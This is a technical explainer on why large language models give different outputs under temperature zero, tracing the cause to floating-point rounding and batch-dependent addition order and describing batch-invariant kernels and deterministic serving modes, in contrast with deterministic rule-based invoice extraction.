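# Non-determinism in large language model outputs and the replacement of deterministic legacy software

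## What determinism means, and how a language model produces text

A computer program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Most business software is deterministic. For example, a payroll program that computes a net salary of 3,212.40 today will compute the same salary tomorrow from the same figures. A large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue a text, is often non-deterministic. A company can send the same request twice to a model on a provider's servers and get two different replies, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. This does little harm in a chat, but it becomes a practical problem when the model takes over work from older software, because the users, testers and auditors of that software have built their procedures around getting the same answer every time.

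Much of the older software consists of rule-based pipelines, which process records using explicit instructions such as lookups, if-then rules and text patterns. Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013), in *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, classified 41 commercial products that extract names and similar items from text. They found that 45 percent of all the products, and 67 percent of those from large vendors, used only rules. By contrast, only six of 177 academic papers from the preceding decade relied solely on rules. The survey long predates today's language models, but it shows how much rule-based software there was to replace.

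### What rules give their owners

Suppose an accounts department receives this invoice and needs its issue date:

```
Invoice no. 20417
Invoice date: 03/04/2026
Due date: 3 May 2026
Total: EUR 1,180.00
```

The text contains two dates. A pipeline can pick out the right one with a regular expression, or regex, a written pattern that a program matches against text:

```
Invoice date:\s*(\d{2}/\d{2}/\d{4})
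```

The pattern matches the exact text "Invoice date:", then any amount of blank space, then two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits. The round brackets mark the part to return. On this invoice, the result is 03/04/2026. The pattern does not match the due date, which follows a different label.

The extracted date is still ambiguous, since 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The due date does not resolve the ambiguity, because it falls 30 days after 3 April and 60 days after 4 March, and suppliers use both payment terms. A rule-based pipeline resolves it with a rule that specifies the date format. For example, invoice2data, an open-source program that reads invoices with regexes, uses supplier templates. Its sample template for Microsoft's Hong Kong invoices contains a date pattern much like the one above and a line that sets the format to day first.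 The program then interprets the date the same way on every invoice that matches the template.

Now a new supplier sends an invoice with a different layout:

```
Issued 3 April 2026
Pay by 3 May 2026
```

The words "Invoice date:" do not occur in the input, so the regex matches nothing and the program returns an empty field. It will do this every time it runs on that input.

Owners of such software may not notice how much they rely on this repetition. *Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (Kassaie and Tompa, 2025) makes it a formal requirement, defining an extractor as deterministic if it returns the same values across multiple runs. The paper's own rules, which resemble the invoice regex, find the dates that follow the headings ADMISSION DATE and DISCHARGE DATE in hospital discharge summaries. The paper also cautions that some programs in JAPE, a rule language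 for text processing, can depend on the time of day or on a random seed, so explicit rules alone do not guarantee determinism.

Rules also supply a reason for each output. Kassaie and Tompa's extractors return each value with its position in the document. In one summary, for example, the date 05/16/2004 comes from the ten characters that start at position 216. To see why the system recorded that date, an auditor can check the text at that position and the rule that matched it.

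Determinism also makes software easy to test. The owner stores a few hundred invoices with their correct dates, and after each change to the software a regression test compares every new result with the stored one. *AgentAssay* (2026) writes this comparison as `f(x) == y`. *CASPER* (2026) notes that in traditional software, one failed case is enough to indicate that a change broke something. When outputs vary from run to run, a single pass or failure may be due to chance. Testers then have to run each case many times or look for a drop across a group of related cases, and both take more work than comparing two strings.

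A developer can fix a failure that recurs. The program will miss the date on the new supplier's invoice every time it runs with the same template. invoice2data's *Frequently asked Questions* recommend copying the template of a supplier with a similar layout, running the program in debug mode to see which text it extracted and what matched, and adjusting the regex. Here, a second date pattern that looks for the word "Issued" would be enough, since the program accepts several patterns per field. The developer then adds the invoice to the regression set, so the next test run will show whether a later change has brought the failure back.

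Writing rules takes labour, and the rules miss some cases. Chiticariu and colleagues list tedious manual work among the drawbacks of rules. Kassaie and Tompa wrote patterns for only the most common phrasings, and their date program found matches in 487 of 889 discharge summaries. A language model needs no separate pattern for each layout, which is much of its appeal.

### How a model produces text

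A language model works on tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token on the list. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for a possible next action by a customer-support system: `lookup_order`, `escalate_case`, `ask_clarify` and `deny_request`. The model condenses the customer's message into a short list of numbers, (1.0, 0.5). Each token also has its own list, fixed during training, which for `lookup_order` is (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the token's logit, 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant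 added in one case, gives logits of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 for the other three tokens.

A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the vocabulary has $K$ tokens and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, which owes its name to a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, controls how far the highest score dominates. Hydari and Iqbal's four logits give these probabilities:

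| Token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| `escalate_case` | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| `ask_clarify` | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| `deny_request` | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software usually samples from this distribution. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. If the number is 0.70 and the temperature is 1, the software picks `escalate_case`, because `lookup_order` covers 0 to 0.637 and `escalate_case` covers 0.637 to 0.839. At a temperature of 0.5, `lookup_order` covers 0 to 0.869, so the same number gives `lookup_order`.

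Output can be repeatable even when the model samples its tokens. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model produce the same tokens if they start with the same weights (the numbers fixed in training), the same text and the same generator state. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and so produce the same token, which leaves their texts and generator states equal for the next step. Hydari and Iqbal also supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor and checks that the sampled sequences match.

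Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest logit. A temperature of zero normally means greedy decoding. The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and software skips it for that setting. If two tokens tie exactly, software follows a fixed convention, typically picking the one with the lower position in the vocabulary.

The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, so a difference at one step can alter every later step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. A different token can also change more than the wording. In the support example, one token determines whether the system looks up an order or escalates the case.

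With greedy decoding, an ideal machine with infinitely precise arithmetic would return the same completion for a prompt on every run, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The weights do not change after training, and the model computes logits from text through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and similar operations. Real machines round their numbers, and the way a server groups requests can alter the rounding enough to change which token has the highest logit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) separates intentional non-determinism, which comes from sampling, from unintentional non-determinism, where the logits themselves vary between identical requests. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the intentional kind, and fixing the seed only makes the sampling repeatable.

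### Same text, same value, same meaning

Whether two outputs count as the same depends on how someone uses them. Suppose a model returns "2026-04-03" for the invoice on one run and "Issue date: 2026-04-03" on the next. The bytes differ, but a program that strips the label and stores the date gets the same value from both. Free-text replies can agree in meaning alone. An accountant would treat "The customer has 30 days to pay" and "Payment is due within 30 days of issue" alike, though they share few words. Software cannot confirm that agreement by comparing strings. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) mentions methods that use another language model as the judge, but that model's judgments may also vary.

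A model's outputs can agree in value far more often than they agree in text. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, asked five models, all since superseded, the same multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One set had 250 questions about humorous misspellings of band and film names, with a few worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o did not produce the same text all ten times for any of these questions, but it chose the same answer all ten times for 95.2 percent of them. A human reader would hardly notice the variation, but it could cause a program that expects the answer in one exact format to fail.

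Agreement in average accuracy is weaker still. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compared results on school mathematics problems with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations for prompts that begin alike. With one model, Qwen3-8B, the text changed on 47 percent of problems, while accuracy moved by a tenth of a percentage point because 1.5 percent of the problems went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. These changes would matter to a department that pays individual invoices, even if a researcher reporting the overall score could ignore them, because an error on one supplier's bill does not cancel an error on another's.

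*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) makes a reasonable case for requiring only near-agreement between runs. It says the standard of bit-identical output was inherited from older processors and makes little sense on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run today's models. It proposes treating the model like a conscientious research assistant, who would label the same data almost, but not exactly, the same way each time. This suits work in which thousands of labels feed one statistic, but it works much less well for auditing a particular decision. Verma reserves exact replay for tasks of that sort, such as forensic audits and debugging software.

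A model's output may repeat from run to run on one machine but differ on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that greedy outputs changed with the number or version of GPUs. Software updates can also change output on the same machine. The revised version of *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that an update to the researcher's own GPU setup changed the scores from a fixed model under greedy decoding. Commercial services are also subject to version drift, where output changes because the provider changed the model or the software around it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that providers make some of these changes silently. In contrast, the owner of rule-based software usually decides when it changes.

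### Repeatability, accuracy and sensitivity

A deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time. If an invoice pipeline uses a template that reads dates as day first, it will record a 4 March invoice from an American supplier as 3 April on every run. It will still pass its regression tests if someone copied the expected answers from the software's earlier output. Language models also make stable errors. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) scored stability separately from accuracy and found that Google's Gemini was partly consistent in giving inaccurate replies.

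Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o ten times on 100 college mathematics questions. The model answered 44 correctly on every run and gave the same wrong answer every time on 6. On another 44 it was right on some runs and wrong on others, and on the last 6 it was always wrong, but its answer varied. Perfect repeatability would not correct the 6 stable errors, though better knowledge of mathematics would help. On the 44 mixed questions, repeatability alone would make the model give the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. Instability also compounds when one step feeds the next. Four classifiers in a row, each 95 percent stable, give the expected result only about 81 percent of the time if their deviations are independent.

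Sensitivity to small changes in the input is a separate property from determinism. The invoice regex is deterministic but extremely sensitive, and it returns nothing if the label is written "Invoice Date:" with a capital D. A model may handle the capital letter correctly and still vary between runs on the original invoice. A test for non-determinism therefore has to hold the entire input fixed, including parts that the user never sees. Hydari and Iqbal point out that many applications assemble the model's input afresh for each request from stored memory, search results and instructions. If any of these has changed since the last run, the model has received a new input, and a different reply is not evidence of non-determinism.

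## One prompt run a thousand times: why temperature zero does not give identical text

In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large, freely downloadable language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

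All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Eight replies can make at most eight versions, so at least 72 of the 80 versions came from later splits among the replies that named Queens.

The company then changed its server software so that additions always happened in the same order, repeated the test, and got 1,000 identical replies. The model, prompt and temperature had not changed, so this is good evidence that the earlier variation came from the server's arithmetic.

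### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the point goes. The format has to round any result that needs more digits. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a decimal format of three digits, in which 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Suppose a program has to add a further 23.4. It can do so in two ways:

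```
(1230 + 23.4) + 23.4  →  1250 + 23.4  =  1273.4  →  1270
1230 + (23.4 + 23.4)  →  1230 + 46.8  =  1276.8  →  1280
```

The exact total is 1,276.8. In ordinary arithmetic (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but here the two differ because rounding happens after each step. The first method rounds off part of each small number in turn, while the second loses less by adding the small numbers together first. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines wrote a short script that added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

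Three digits is close to the precision language models use. Servers commonly run them in bfloat16, a format that keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, for example, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart. The older formats float16 and float32 are more precise, keeping 11 and 24 binary digits. Real models also compute longer sums than Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, where a logit was the sum of two products. In a real model, a logit is the sum of thousands of products, and the numbers that go into it come from dozens of earlier layers that each computed similar sums.

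### How other people's requests change the order

This matters because the server often adds the numbers in a different order from one run to the next, because of how it divides the work. A GPU contains many processing cores, and a server keeps them busy by processing waiting requests together as a batch. Small programs called kernels carry out the individual operations, such as multiplying two matrices.

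When the batch is large, there are enough separate sums for the kernel to give each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is small, this would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial results at the end. Splitting a sum changes how the additions are grouped. In the three-digit example, a core that adds all the numbers from left to right gets 1,270. If one core holds the 1,230 while another adds the two small numbers, the result is 1,280. Kernels may also use different hardware instructions for small batches, and these instructions can add numbers in a different order.

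Thinking Machines showed the effect with a few lines of code that multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a block of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, even though mathematically the other rows have no bearing on it. The computation lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch.

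The order of additions can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. Attention, the operation in which a model weighs the earlier tokens of a text, adds up contributions in blocks. If a block holds 32 tokens, a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the server has already stored results for the first 80 tokens and handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the stored part and two for the rest, so the additions group differently. This helps to explain why prefix caching can change a model's text. Switching attention software can change it too. Verma changed only the attention software within one serving program and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

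On a busy service, the batch size keeps changing as requests arrive and finish. A customer's request may share the GPU with three others at one moment and with thirty a minute later. The number of other requests can change the order of addition, and so the last digits of the request's logits, even though no information passes between requests. The server as a whole can still be deterministic, in which case replaying exactly the same traffic would give every customer the same reply. But customers can't see or control the traffic, so to them the service is non-deterministic. Thinking Machines notes that the same thing happens on servers that use CPUs or Google's TPU chips.

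Rule-based software does not behave this way. A regex that reads the date on an invoice gives the same result however many other invoices are in the queue. A developer who tests a model like older software can therefore miss the variation. If the developer sends ten identical requests one after another to an idle server, each runs in a batch of one, and all ten will probably return the same text. The variation will appear only once the system has other users.

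### What is right and wrong about the usual explanation

Many accounts give a different reason for the variation. They point out that the cores of a GPU work in parallel and finish at unpredictable moments, and conclude that additions happen in an unpredictable order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, explain it this way. (Their paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

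Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In some kernels, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the same input can give different results. But according to Thinking Machines, a language model usually generates text without any such additions, because developers have found ways to fix the order with little loss of speed. This kind of addition is more common in training.

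Experiments support this. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each of their test texts through a model twice alone and once in a batch. The two solo runs had the same top token in every valid experiment, but the batched run sometimes had a different one. They also found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 changed the logits in exactly the same way and changed the same number of tokens. The kernels probably used the same order of addition for all three sizes, since random timing would be unlikely to produce such an exact match.

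Because the batch causes the variation, engineers can remove it by writing kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, as Thinking Machines did. If timing were the cause, nobody could expect two runs on a GPU to agree. Yuan and colleagues compared servers with different batch sizes and hardware, which change the order of addition whether or not timing plays any role, so their measurements do not depend on their explanation.

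### When a disturbance changes a token

Most disturbances have no visible effect. Under greedy decoding, whether a disturbance changes the chosen token depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. Suppose the leading token has a logit of 14.0625 and the runner-up has 14. In a different batch, the first might fall by one bfloat16 step to 14 and the second might rise by one step to 14.0625. Greedy decoding would then choose the runner-up, a change called a token flip. If the gap had been 2, the same disturbance would not have changed the token. If no logit moves by more than ε, a flip requires a gap of at most 2ε, because in the worst case the leader falls by ε while the runner-up rises by ε.

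Yuan and colleagues give an example from a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In another run of the same question, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. Under the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the power of the gap between their scores, so we can calculate the gap from these figures. It was about 0.125 in the first run and almost exactly zero in the second. That small shift was enough to change which token was most likely, and the two answers diverged.

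Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how the risk depends on the gap. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, predict the next token in float16 at 32,640 points in a set of Wikipedia texts. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 flipped the top token at 62 points, or 0.19 percent. All 62 were among the 1,405 points with a gap below 0.05, so about one in 23 of those flipped.

The threshold of 0.05 is not universal, however. It depends above all on the number format, as a second set of runs with the same model on an NVIDIA L4 chip made clear:

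| Format | Binary digits kept | Smallest non-zero disturbance | Standard deviation of disturbances | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0837 | 320 |

The smallest disturbance is 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in float32. These ratios are expected, because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits than float16 (2³ = 8) and float16 has 13 fewer than float32 (2¹³ = 8,192). The paper describes the scaling as exact, but that fits the first comparison better than the second. The standard deviation also changes by a factor of 8 between bfloat16 and float16, but by a factor of only about 870 between float16 and float32. The paper attributes this to float32 being fine enough to show the accumulated rounding errors themselves, while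 the coarser formats round about half of them to zero.

In bfloat16, flips can happen at wider gaps. In a version of the model that the two researchers had trained on school mathematics, the median gap at a flip was 0.125 and the largest was 0.5. Other models can have larger disturbances. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how far batching moved any of the 50 highest logits in five bfloat16 models. The largest shift was 0.52 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and 4.21 for Qwen2.5-7B. Engineers therefore have to measure which gaps are safe for the model and format they use.

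The shape of the input matters as well, sometimes in surprising ways. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the length of the text and the size of the batch, and counted how many steps had any disturbance in the logit gap. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in bfloat16:

| Text length in tokens | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
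| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 512 tokens the model was batch-invariant by accident, presumably because the kernels used the same order of addition for every batch size tested. A tester who used only texts of this length would conclude that there was no problem, but it would reappear with texts of 384 tokens. The authors present this as a warning about measurement, not as a remedy, since the safe lengths may change with the model, the chip or the software. A published flip rate is therefore of little use without the text length and batch size.

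The evidence does not show that small batches are consistently more stable than large ones. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran questions 50 times each, batched with randomly chosen other questions, and found that token probabilities varied more as the batch grew from 2 to 16. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend between 2 and 64. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware while holding the batch size fixed, and saw slightly less variation with larger batches. The three teams used different models, chips and methods, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but they do suggest that a batch size should be tested before it is chosen for stability.

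### How rare flips add up

Chu and colleagues measured how often flips occur in generated text. They compared the output of a request in a larger batch with that of a reference run with a fixed order of addition, and counted the positions where the tokens differed. They stopped counting at the first difference in each text, because after that the model is continuing two different texts, so further differences are expected. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming tasks, between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of tokens flipped.

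One flip is enough to make two texts differ. If each token has the same probability *p* of flipping, the chance that a text of *n* tokens has no flip at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one flip is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For the lowest and highest rates that Chu and colleagues found, this gives:

| Length of text | Flip rate 0.3% | Flip rate 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
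| 10 tokens | 3% | 12% |
| 100 tokens | 26% | 73% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% | over 99.9% |

A model that chooses the same token at least 98.7 percent of the time can still produce a different paragraph in most runs.

The formula assumes that flips are independent and that every token carries the same risk. Some evidence supports this as an approximation. Chu and colleagues tracked the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, and found that these results' deviation from the reference run stayed level until the first flip, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. Long texts therefore seem to diverge more often mainly because they contain more tokens, although Yuan and colleagues describe rounding errors as accumulating as the text grows, which would put later tokens at greater risk.

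The formula also fits data from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. Their mathematics-trained model flipped 197 times in about 30,000 steps (roughly 0.66 percent), and its answers averaged 119 tokens. From these numbers, the formula predicts that 54 percent of answers will differ between a batch of one and a batch of 32, and 53.8 percent did.

For a single prompt, however, the formula can be badly wrong, because the risk is concentrated at the few places where the model's top candidate tokens are nearly tied, and these places vary by prompt. In the Feynman experiment, the first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs, and the 103rd varied. The formula is better read as an average over many prompts, and even then it tends to be too high when prompts differ in risk. Suppose half of all prompts never produce a flip and the other half produce flips at a rate of 0.6 percent per token. The average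 rate is 0.3 percent, for which the formula gives a 26 percent chance of a flip within 100 tokens. The true figure is 23 percent, because the flips are concentrated in fewer texts.

### Why short, clear-cut answers vary less

A short answer has fewer tokens that could flip, and each is less likely to flip if the right answer is obvious. Fu and colleagues found that batching disturbed logits by similar amounts whether or not the model was confident, but the effect on probabilities depended heavily on confidence. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 50 percent and the gap between their logits moves by 0.1, one rises to 52.5 percent and becomes the more likely choice. If the leading token already has 99 percent, the same movement changes its probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, and it remains by far the most likely choice.

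For many tokens, the model strongly favours one candidate. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's mathematics-trained model, the median gap between the top two logits was 6.25, which makes the leading token more than 500 times as probable as the runner-up. A model that copies an invoice number or a clearly labelled date from a document should have a similarly clear favourite for most tokens. Since it produces only ten or so tokens, it will usually give the same answer every time.

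The invoice dated 03/04/2026 is a harder case. Most of the tokens in the answer are still easy to predict, but the month could be March or April. If the logits for the two months are nearly equal, the batch may determine which one the model outputs. Batching therefore has its greatest effect on the records where the model's prediction was already least certain.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how likely an answer is to change between runs, without dozens of repeat runs. A company could, for instance, send an invoice to a clerk whenever the model's top two candidates for the month had similar probabilities. A large gap would mean that batching was unlikely to change the date, but the date could still be wrong.

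### Reasoning models and changes of hardware

Short answers lose much of this protection when the model reasons first. Reasoning models write out their working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Even when the answer is a single number, one flipped token anywhere in the working can change the steps that follow and may change the answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with seven or eight billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They ran each model on 12 server configurations: two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), either two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The number of GPUs matters because a server that splits a model across several GPUs has to combine partial results from each, which changes the order of addition again. Different types of GPU may also carry out the same operation differently.

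The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. These are the numbers of problems it solved on A100 chips:

| Set-up | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs, bfloat16 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 GPUs, bfloat16 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 or 4 GPUs, float32 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The same model with the same prompts solved between 11 and 16 problems, depending on settings that most users never see. In the more precise float32 format, it solved 13 every time, slightly below its bfloat16 average.

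Across all 12 configurations, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 9.15 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", though the gap between the best and worst results was larger. The test had only 30 problems, so each one was worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of just 1.04 points. But for 99.6 percent of those problems, the 12 configurations did not all give the same text, and the first difference came after 65 tokens on average.

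The length of the answers also varied. On the competition problems, the reasoning model's token count for a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 across the configurations, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and stopped the others at 2,048. Still, on a service that charges by the token, differences of thousands of tokens can noticeably change the bill for the same question.

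Yuan and colleagues also looked for more stable configurations. The A100 disturbed token probabilities slightly more than the L40S did. On the L40S, using four GPUs often disturbed them more than using two, but on the A100 the reverse was frequently true. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. A business that runs its own model can remove variation from hardware by keeping the hardware fixed, but variation from the batch remains.

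### What mixture-of-experts models may add

Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model, which could make it more sensitive to small numerical differences. Its layers contain many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its weights every time. The router scores the experts and keeps those with the highest scores, so a near-tie can occur in any layer, just as it can at the end in greedy decoding. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another. Experts 7 and 8 have different weights, so a difference in the last digit of a score can become a much larger difference in the result.

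*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running the same weights in two programs, one for generating text and one for training. In a dense model, only 0.003 percent of the logits compared differed by more than 0.5 between the programs, compared with 9.87 percent in a mixture-of-experts model from the same family. The two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the mixture-of-experts model's 24 layers, and the more layers where the choices differed, the further apart the logits were.

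Yu and colleagues conclude that routing is a major amplifier of the disturbance but not its only source. Even at tokens where the programs had chosen the same experts in every layer, the disturbance was about three times as large as in the dense model. They say that disagreements at earlier tokens might be responsible, but they could not tell from their data.

Experiments that control which experts the router selects give stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a method that records which experts the text-generating program used and makes the training program use the same ones. When *Relax* (2026) applied it to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the mismatch between the two programs fell by about 38 percent. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026)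 describes a similar test on models with compressed weights. Changes of expert accounted for 7 to 15 percent of the token flips under severe compression, to 4 bits per weight, and 48 to 66 percent under mild compression, to 8 bits. Routing thus accounted for a larger share of the flips when the disturbance was smaller, and the same may be true of the small disturbances that come from batching.

That last step is a guess, because these experiments compared different programs or versions of the weights, not different batches. They make it plausible that mixture-of-experts models flip more often than dense ones on a busy server, but they don't show how much more often. The flip rates of 0.3 to 1.3 percent come from dense models, so they may be too low for a mixture-of-experts model like Qwen3-235B.

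In some mixture-of-experts designs, other people's requests could affect the choice of experts even if the arithmetic were exact. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes image-recognition models in which each expert could take only a limited number of tokens per batch, so tokens from different images competed for places. Adding numbers in a fixed order would not remove this competition. In the Feynman experiment, a fixed order made all 1,000 replies identical, which suggests that rounding alone caused the 80 versions. But every request in that experiment carried the same prompt, so it did not test how a mixture-of-experts model behaves when a public service receives varied requests.

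## Inference servers built to return the same text every time

Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies about Feynman by replacing the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. On a single GPU, these are the only operations in a language model that add up many numbers, and the batch can change the order of addition. The other operations work on one number at a time. Researchers have since found ways to get repeatable text with less computation, but they all require the operator to hold certain conditions fixed.

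### Batch-invariant kernels

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the model at a steady scale. For each token, the kernel squares a row of several thousand numbers, averages the squares, and divides every number in the row by the square root of that average. A batch-invariant kernel gives each row to a single core. When there are more rows than cores, a core processes several rows in turn, and the order of addition within each row stays the same. When there are fewer rows than cores, some cores stay idle, which loses little time because small batches finish quickly.

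Matrix multiplication produces a grid of numbers, each a long sum. The kernel cuts the grid into tiles and gives each tile to a core. In an example from Thinking Machines, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers is cut into tiles of 128 by 128, which makes only 64 tiles. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has more than 100 cores, so some would be idle. The simplest way to keep results the same across batches is to accept the idle cores and use one tile size and one hardware instruction for every batch.

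With this method, Thinking Machines' kernels ran about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the same kernels on an H100 and found a peak speed 63 percent lower than the library's, partly because the kernels did not use the chip's newer features.

Attention is harder. To produce a new token, the model reads stored results for all the earlier ones. It does this one token at a time, so with a long text and few requests, most of the GPU would be idle unless the kernel split the work. A standard kernel works out how many pieces it needs to fill the GPU and makes them equal. The number of pieces therefore depends on the batch. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. For 1,000 stored tokens, the groupings are:

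```
Four equal pieces:     250 + 250 + 250 + 250
Two equal pieces:      500 + 500
Fixed size of 256:     256 + 256 + 256 + 232
```

With a fixed piece size of 256 tokens, the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768. If the server instead always used four equal pieces, their size would depend on how many tokens it processed together. They would hold 250 tokens each when it processed the thousandth token alone, but 300 each when it processed that token with the 200 that follow it, as it might when reading a long prompt. The additions for the thousandth token would then group differently. The server also has to store the results for new tokens alongside the old ones before attention starts, so that the two sets do not fill separate blocks.

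Thinking Machines published its first timings in September 2025. It ran the model Qwen3-8B on one GPU using vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, and generated about 100 tokens for each of 1,000 requests. This took 26 seconds with default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention implementation. The company had not put much effort into speed, so these are timings for a first attempt.

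### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in late 2026

Twelve days later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another popular open-source server program. The mode uses the same kernels, and vLLM has a similar one. Operators turn on either mode with one setting when they start the server.

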